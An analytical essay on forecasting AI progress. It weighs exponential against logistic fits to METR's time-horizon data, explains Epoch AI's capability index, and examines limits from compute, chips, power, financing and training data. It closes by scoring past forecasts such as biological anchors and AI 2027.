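Scott Alexander's leading example of a levelling-off curve came from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's original time horizons for 15 record-setting models, plotted by release date and ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025. On that curve, the best horizon would gain fewer minutes each month after that date.

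A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. The best models around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so the ceiling must have been a little over three hours.

By mean squared error, the curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential. Its error was 27, against 340 for METR's, which corresponds to typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes. But METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% miss counts equally for every model, while Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the raw times, where a few long horizons dominate. Predicting 10 minutes for a model whose horizon is 5 adds 25 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300. A curve can therefore have the lower mean squared error despite large percentage errors for the models from 2019 to 2023.

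The shape of the curve therefore depends on the models of 2025. From o3 in April to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the horizon rose from 94 to 173 minutes, by a fairly steady number of minutes each month. A logistic curve is almost straight near its middle, so the fit put the middle in this period. The same rise also amounts to a doubling every eight months, which is close to METR's trend.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two errors is unfair and that they judged each curve on the data used to fit it. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

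The next models scored above the three-hour ceiling. Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the paper's data, scored 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR published that result in December, before the paper appeared. The interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so a three-hour ceiling was still possible. Opus 4.6's result ruled it out in February, since the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours.

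Their second model is more interesting because it has a mechanism. It splits the horizon into a part from the base model and a part from training in written reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each part follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. The reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. The base part passed its turning point in November 2024, and the fitted turning point for the reasoning part is 6 June 2026. Because the parts multiply, a new technique can keep the total growing after an older one has levelled off. Ge and colleagues concluded that progress would plateau without another breakthrough.

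This version stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. At a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have been around six hours by then. A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point, so the model capped the horizon at roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached that limit in February, and the November results are more than three times that limit.

### What a higher ceiling would look like

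Results from the later models rule out a ceiling of three hours, and probably one of 12, but not a much higher one. For example, when an exponential trend reaches E hours, a logistic curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of 50 hours reaches E/(1 + E/50) hours. When the exponential trend is at 5 hours, the logistic curve is therefore at about 4.5.

| Doublings from now | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 50 hours | Gap |
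|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 4.5 hours | 9% |
| 1 | 10 hours | 8.3 hours | 17% |
| 2 | 20 hours | 14.3 hours | 29% |
| 3 | 40 hours | 22.2 hours | 44% |
| 4 | 80 hours | 30.8 hours | 62% |

With a ceiling ten times as high as the latest value, the two curves differ by only 9% now and by 44% three doublings later. Opus 4.5's interval ran from about half its central value to more than twice it, which is wide enough to hide even the larger gap. Combining many models helps only partly, because they are all tested on the same tasks and any errors in the human completion times affect all of their results.

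METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data because early data barely constrain the ceiling, the level at which such a curve would flatten. This is a good reason not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, but it also means that a good exponential fit is weak evidence that no ceiling is near.

### How the ECI works

The ECI depends less on any one set of tasks, because Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI applied the method to individual questions when it built a mathematics index to compare with the ECI:

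P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates all of these together from the table of results. The ECI treats whole benchmarks in much the same way.

Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a medium one, while model B scores 80% on the medium one and 10% on a hard one. B is clearly stronger, and its two scores show how much harder the hard benchmark is than the medium one. Epoch can therefore place GPT-4 and a model from 2026 on one scale, even though the early benchmarks are now too easy to be useful and GPT-4 would fail almost every question on the latest ones.

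The method doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the difference between those two models. METR uses a similar method but ties difficulty to how long tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch gives up that link to combine many benchmarks, which makes its index harder to interpret.

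Under this formula, if a model's ability rises by the same amount every year, its odds of success on a given question multiply by the same factor every year. Likewise, if β stays the same, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by a constant factor. Linear growth in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so a straight ECI line doesn't contradict METR's steep curve.

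### The break in 2024

Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. This measures how well the curves predict new data, whereas Ge and colleagues compared how well curves matched the data they were fitted to.

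For the first three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result held up when Epoch changed which models it counted. However, several continuously accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data show that progress sped up, but not whether it sped up once or is still accelerating.

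On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. Epoch suggests this may explain the difference, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and RL works best. WeirdML, the exception, also involves programming, which suggests that the speed-up may depend on how closely a test resembles the way developers train their models. But one exception with little early data can't establish that.

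Exponential growth in the time horizon appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so if the line steepens partway through, growth over the whole period was faster than exponential. Two exponentials, with a change around 2024, fit the data better than METR's original single exponential. That change came before Anthropic's speed-up, and for a forecast based on Lindy's law, the current pace is about two years old.

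Early in 2026, some forecasters expected the doubling time to return to seven months once RL took up a large share of training compute. In METR's November results, it was still well short of that, at 3.6 months. There is also no sign of further acceleration, since the January estimate for models since 2024 was slightly shorter, at 89 days (about 2.9 months), although the two estimates are based on different tasks.

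### Equal steps and equal gains

To say that ability is growing exponentially, we need to measure it in units that represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Degrees Celsius work this way for temperature. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI does. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but a small rise in score might reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any.

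Nguyen and Fithian tested part of this on METR's data. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 2-minute tasks therefore needs little more ability to do 30-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

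The best models crossed that flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, but it probably doesn't explain the faster growth since then. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's curve. METR's straight-line method had smoothed over the flat stretch. The growth on METR's chart is therefore real growth in the models' ability to do these tasks, but the labels in minutes are unreliable in the flat stretch.

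Plotting ability directly doesn't solve Lewis's problem, because equal steps in log-odds may not be equally valuable. Hours of expert labour at least have a market price. If an employer pays twice as much for an eight-hour task as for a four-hour one, then doubling the horizon means the model can take on jobs that cost twice as much to hire out.

That meaning weakens as tasks get longer. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people can't easily split up, so it treats a set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task. Few people spend months alone on work that can't be divided, and timing them would be slow and expensive. Nguyen and Fithian add that the pattern seen so far may not hold for longer tasks, because another flat or steep stretch could lie beyond the current range.

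### Software tasks and other work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic score. METR says its human times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knows the project might finish a 2-hour task much faster. In METR's earlier experiments, agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their measured performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

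METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI, so a time horizon means little there, however well the models perform. Nguyen and Fithian cite low correlations between human time and AI difficulty in METR's own trial on video tasks and in a study of a broad range of economic tasks.

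The November update included tasks that call for judgment. METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, who has long argued that benchmarks overstate usefulness, said these results did not surprise him. Models can therefore have a week-long horizon on checkable tasks and still fail at some tasks that call for judgment, but two examples can't show how fast they are improving at the latter.

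In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the trend with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own employees' use of AI. Extrapolating METR's results using the ECI, he estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models, the extrapolated horizon is still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

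The gap is too large to ignore, but it has several causes. One side of the comparison is an extrapolation, and employees choose which jobs to give to an agent. Impossible or badly described jobs also have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If 15% of requests can't succeed for these reasons, the agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% can't succeed, the agent has no 80% horizon, even if it can do week-long tasks.

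Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the extrapolations, but OpenAI's results at the 50% success level suggest faster growth. Its agents' success on jobs of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which nearly triples the odds. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, the horizon doubled about every four months, close to METR's pace. This estimate could be too high or too low if employees changed the kinds of jobs they hand over. Still, it suggests that the agents' horizon is far shorter on real research work than on METR's tasks, but may be growing at a similar rate.

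### 50% and 80% success

METR reports the 50% horizon because that is the one it can estimate most precisely, not because half-reliable agents are useful. An agent that fails half the time can save work if a person can check the result quickly. If mistakes are serious or hard to spot, the 80% horizon or one with a higher success rate is more relevant. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

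In METR's formula, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by 4^(−1/β), which is about a fifth for GPT-5. If β is the same for every model, both horizons grow at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that using a single β for all models predicted unseen results better than METR's separate β for each model on 11 of 12 scores. This supports METR's view that the two horizons grow at the same rate, though their growth can differ for a while. From o3 to GPT-5, for example, the 50% horizon rose by about half and the 80% horizon by a quarter.

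The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon also depends on the work. OpenAI's internal results imply a 50% horizon of around two hours and an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, a ratio of roughly ten. The ratio is four to six on METR's tasks and would be three under Ord's half-life model. In OpenAI's results, success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so more of the failures must come from something other than task length. For customers who need reliable work, the tasks models can handle may therefore be shorter, relative to METR's headline 50% horizon, than METR's own 80% figures imply.

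### What could keep a doubling steady

According to the earlier arguments, the horizon would double at a steady rate if the error rate fell by a constant percentage each year or if the horizon grew as a power of training compute. When the horizon was doubling every seven months, it grew 3.6-fold a year while training compute grew about fourfold, so the two were almost proportional. Since 2024 the horizon has grown 10- to 17-fold a year. Training compute alone could explain that only if the horizon grew as compute to the power of about 1.7 to 2.1. More plausibly, developers added something else, and the timing suggests it was RL and longer reasoning.

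Ge and colleagues prove a theorem that offers a third mechanism, a series of techniques that each follow an S-curve. The theorem treats the horizon as a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced turning points. All the curves grow exponentially at first, and each stops contributing once it passes its turning point, so total growth slows as each technique matures. METR's trend sped up in 2024 instead. Unlike the theorem, the model that Ge and colleagues fitted allows growth to speed up, because its reasoning part adds nothing until reasoning models exist.

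In a model of that second type, growth stays steady only if new techniques keep arriving at regular intervals. If each one eventually multiplies the horizon by ten, a seven-month doubling time requires a new technique about every two years, and a 3.6-month doubling time requires one every year. Forecasters can't tell from the curve whether another technique is coming, because the curve looks the same whether or not one is, until gains from the latest technique have begun to level off.

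## How long compute, data and money can keep growing

Growth in compute and spending is easier to forecast than new techniques, because chip factories, power connections and loans take years to arrange and much of the detail is public. Most estimates based on this information come from one research institute, Epoch AI, so a mistake in its methods would affect many forecasts.

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute, then growing about fourfold a year, could keep up that pace until 2030. It estimated how large a training run each physical constraint would allow:

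| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the time each training step has to wait for the previous one, and adding chips can't remove it. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be possible by 2030. It did not examine in depth whether anyone would pay for it.

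### How fast compute is growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that at that pace, the largest training runs of 2030 would use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

Developers now rarely publish their compute figures, so the recent part of this trend is poorly documented. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sam McCandlish has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is another reason not to assume that every leading developer has followed the trend.

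A company's total compute is easier to estimate. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But the company also needs that compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Growth in training compute could therefore slow even while total compute keeps growing.

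### Chips

An AI chip needs a processor made in one of the most advanced factories, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging process that joins them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of that memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processors. Memory and packaging therefore limited how many AI chips could be made. The factories could make many more processors for AI chips if AI companies outbid the makers of phones and computers.

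Packaging capacity at TSMC, the main supplier, grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and nearly twofold in 2025. Memory is the most expensive part, and its share of component costs has risen from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. AI companies are also taking memory from other buyers. In December 2026, Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* cited an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of all available memory capacity.

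The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year, and a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. Together, these produce about 2.5-fold growth a year (1.70 × 1.49), which accounts for nearly all of the growth in the supply of compute. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving, supply would grow about 1.5-fold a year.

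Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the chips available for a single training run still looks reasonable. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 780 million by the end of 2029, and the central estimate of 100million for a single run would be about an eighth of it.

The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the industry's because they have taken a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, and their share rises from 20% to 80% within five years. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, which is the more recent figure, their share reaches 80% in about three years, at the end of 2028. After that,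 their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production.

### Power and construction

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which drew 27 megawatts. The new run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much as Llama's, or nearly 6 gigawatts (GW). In a later paper with the research organisation EPRI, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4–16 GW.

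The largest AI data center in November 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI reports that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If it keeps doing so, one site will have 6 GW around the end of 2028 and 16 GW in early 2030. Epoch AI expected power to limit growth first, but the power supply has so far grown fast enough.

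Current plans suggest that the computing capacity of the largest AI site will grow more slowly over the next year than it has so far. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the most capacity of any known site, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months. Up to June 2026, the record had doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so any site larger than Hyperion due by January 2028 should already be under construction. Epoch AI could have missed one, though, because its database covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*.

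Past forecasts of construction times have also been too cautious. An earlier Epoch AI essay gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Hyperion, though that may have been the date for the completed site. According to the same essay, xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical.

Developers can get around the limits of a single site by training across several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. They can also train for longer. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that they will last a year around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. Runs much longer than a year are unlikely, because better methods would make the model out of date before it was finished. If runs stopped getting longer,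 annual growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

Long construction times also increase the financial risk. If compute grows fourfold a year and a site takes two years to build, a developer has to order 16 times its present capacity before it knows how profitable that present capacity will be.

### Who pays

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. That adds up to as much as $740 billion, 80% more than the roughly $410 billion the four spent in 2025.

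By late October, these companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total is about four times the 2026 plans, but it includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. It shows how hard it would be for these companies to cut back quickly, rather than how much they will spend each year.

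In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' capital spending was growing by 70% a year, but the cash from their operations by only 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. All five companies were still profitable, but accountants spread the cost of a data center over its useful life, so profits fall later than cash does. Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. The Next Web reported that both companies already had negative free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, by October 2026. They therefore have to fund any further growth in spending from savings, loans or new shares. Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder.

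Lenders were willing to help, at least until the summer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. Google gave similar support for the data centers.

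Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The interest rates support this, since some investors took on Anthropic's risk directly for less than three percentage points of extra interest. But most of the money depended on guarantees from companies that profit from the same boom, and a downturn would hurt them and Anthropic at the same time.

AI shares then fell. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Lower share prices make it more expensive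 to raise money by selling shares, but they don't cancel existing orders, so any effect on compute would appear mostly in 2028 and later. The loans to Anthropic were made before the fall, so they aren't evidence of the terms lenders would offer now.

Analysts already expected spending to level off. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, it rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. The International Energy Agency's projections for solar power were similarly flat and proved too low. Analysts have recently underestimated hyperscaler spending too. Their consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

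### How many years a budget buys

If compute is to grow fourfold a year while each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending has to grow by 4/1.49, or about 2.7-fold, a year. The number of years until a developer reaches a spending limit is then

years = ln(limit/current spending)/ln 2.7

Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Starting from there:

| Most a developer can spend on compute in a year | Years of fourfold growth after 2026 | Last full year on trend |
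|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.7 | 2026 |
| $500 billion | 2.3 | 2028 |
| $1 trillion | 3.0 | 2029 |
| $3 trillion | 4.1 | 2030 |

A tenfold larger budget lets growth continue for only 2.3 more years. The $1 trillion that one developer would need by 2029 is more than the five largest cloud companies together are spending on everything in 2026.

Revenue could pay for part of the growth in compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Its annualised compute spending reached about $40 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic can therefore cover its compute spending from revenue for now. A developer in that position would need revenue to grow nearly 20-fold in three years to stay on trend until 2029.

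If spending stopped growing, compute would grow by only 49% a year, and it would take three and a half years to achieve what now takes one. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that repeating the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

### Text

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use, and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

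The compute needed to train on 300 trillion tokens depends on the size of the model. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, so C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3D². Training on the whole stock would then take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 54 times as much as training Grok 4 took. If compute grows fourfold a year, training runs would reach that size in about three years, or around 2028.

However, developers now use much higher ratios of tokens to parameters, up to 100 times Chinchilla's for frontier models, according to Patel and Han. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same stock supports only 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than Grok 4 used. A developer training with as much compute as Grok 4 would therefore already need other data or a lower ratio.

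More data would postpone the date only slightly. Compute rises with the square of the number of tokens, so if compute grows fourfold each year, the need for text doubles each year, and doubling the supply delays the date by one year. The 2024 study suggested that images, audio and video might triple the available data, which would delay it by about a year and a half.

Developers can also train on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, and that further passes helped less and less. Patel and Han cite an experiment in which dozens of passes over carefully filtered text worked worse than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality. Strict filtering therefore makes a shortage worse, because the text that remains has to be repeated more often.

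### Synthetic data

The other remedy is to train on text written by models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on the output of the one before. The models gradually lost the rarer patterns in the original text and eventually produced nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this doesn't happen if developers keep the human text and add the synthetic text to it, which is closer to what companies do.

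A model can't supply facts it was never given, so synthetic text is most useful when something else adds information. For example, developers can run generated programs or check generated proofs by computer, and keep only the ones that pass. In fields without such checks, a model can still rewrite a badly written page more clearly, but its mistakes go into the training data too.

Patel and Han say the leading companies obviously use synthetic data widely, but they didn't test whether it can extend a dataset without harming the model. They point out that if it can't, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this. Public loss records from 2026 show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses fell faster than before, so a shortage of text had not yet slowed either company, but the records don't show how much synthetic data contributed.

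### Where algorithmic progress comes from

Patel and Han's experiment shows why a shortage of data would matter. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text. Over the six years, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so a new dataset helped old and new models about equally.

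Multiplying them gives 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But Grok 4 used 50 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and the split is probably different at that scale. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so it gains more from filtering. Many improvements in model design do little for a small model but make a large one possible, such as methods that keep a very large run stable or reduce its memory use. The experiment also left out RL and everything companies keep secret.

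In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The combined gain was only a little more than a third of the product of the separate gains, because their effects partly overlapped.

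Most of the rest came from changes whose value grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the network design that transformers replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest loss, and 1/29 to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. Measured in logarithms, 88% of it came from the move to transformers and the switch from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's. This depends on a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters. If they are right, algorithmic progress would slow down along with growth in compute.

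Estimates for complete models are higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the method behind the ECI to compare models' ability with their training compute.

| Source | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small public models, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Estimate examined by Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.5-fold |
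| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study | Language models | 2- to 6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Ability on many benchmarks | 2- to 400-fold, median about 10-fold |

Ho and colleagues call their own direct estimates unreliable. The best supported range for algorithmic progress in frontier pretraining is two- to threefold a year. A figure near tenfold may be right for complete models, but it includes early gains from RL that took unusually little compute. None of the estimates includes a date at which progress will slow. A slowdown would most likely come from too little compute for experiments or too little new data, and help from AI would counteract it.

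### Which input slows first

Growth in spending will probably slow first, because spending is growing much faster than the cash that pays for it. Power has kept to its trend, chip production has grown about as fast as budgets allowed, and developers have so far found ways around the shortage of text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that all the main trends can continue until 2030, but names investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown.

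Fourfold growth in a leading developer's compute will almost certainly end by about 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first, because it would become too expensive for any company. The exact year is much harder to predict. If investors stay nervous, spending could slow in 2027, and compute growth would slow a year or two later, because companies would first finish the sites they have started. If revenue keeps multiplying, fourfold growth could last until 2029, and memory, packaging or the developers' share of the world's chips might limit it before money does.

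## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Some well-known forecasts of AI progress start from trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, while others rely on judgement. Enough time has passed to compare many of them with what happened. The most important milestones, such as AI that matches human experts at nearly everything, are still in the future, so forecasts of those can be scored only on their inputs and intermediate steps.

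### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train AI that would transform the world. She used several comparisons with biology, or "biological anchors", to estimate how much computation this might take. Most started from the computing power of a human brain, and one started from the total computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history. She weighted these anchors and projected the growth of effective compute to find when it would meet the requirement. Her median estimate was in the early 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

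Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Cotra's model using John Crox's 2025 comparison with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but she left out the growing length of training runs. Her large error was to put algorithmic progress at 30% a year, when Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or a tripling. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected.

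To reach the level that such an AI would need, effective compute had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. A simple calculation shows how much the error matters over a distance that large:

| Assumption about algorithms | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 1.3-fold a year | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| The 1.7-fold a year in her main source | 4.7-fold | 18 |
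| Epoch AI's threefold a year | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Epoch AI's figures for every input | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes nearly all of the error in her forecast. She had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly. Later work found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains.

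Some readers of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's date, and that she would have adjusted another input if this one had produced an implausibly early answer. Scott Alexander replied that she had used practically the only relevant study. The table only partly supports him, since her own adjustment accounts for about four of the nine years lost through the algorithmic estimate. But one reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision shortened her timeline through several other changes, so she had other inputs she could have adjusted.

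Using Epoch AI's figures in a later version of the model moves its date for AGI to 2030. That is closer to current opinion, but nobody can yet tell whether either date is right. The model's confidence is easier to criticize. It gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as today's typical forecast, partly because it treated uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers, as the researcher Marius Hobbhahn noted.

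### AI 2027, graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and included dated numerical predictions so that it could check them later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change predicted for 24 months after publication would take 37 months. By July, preliminary figures suggested a pace of about 75%, at which the same change would take 32 months.

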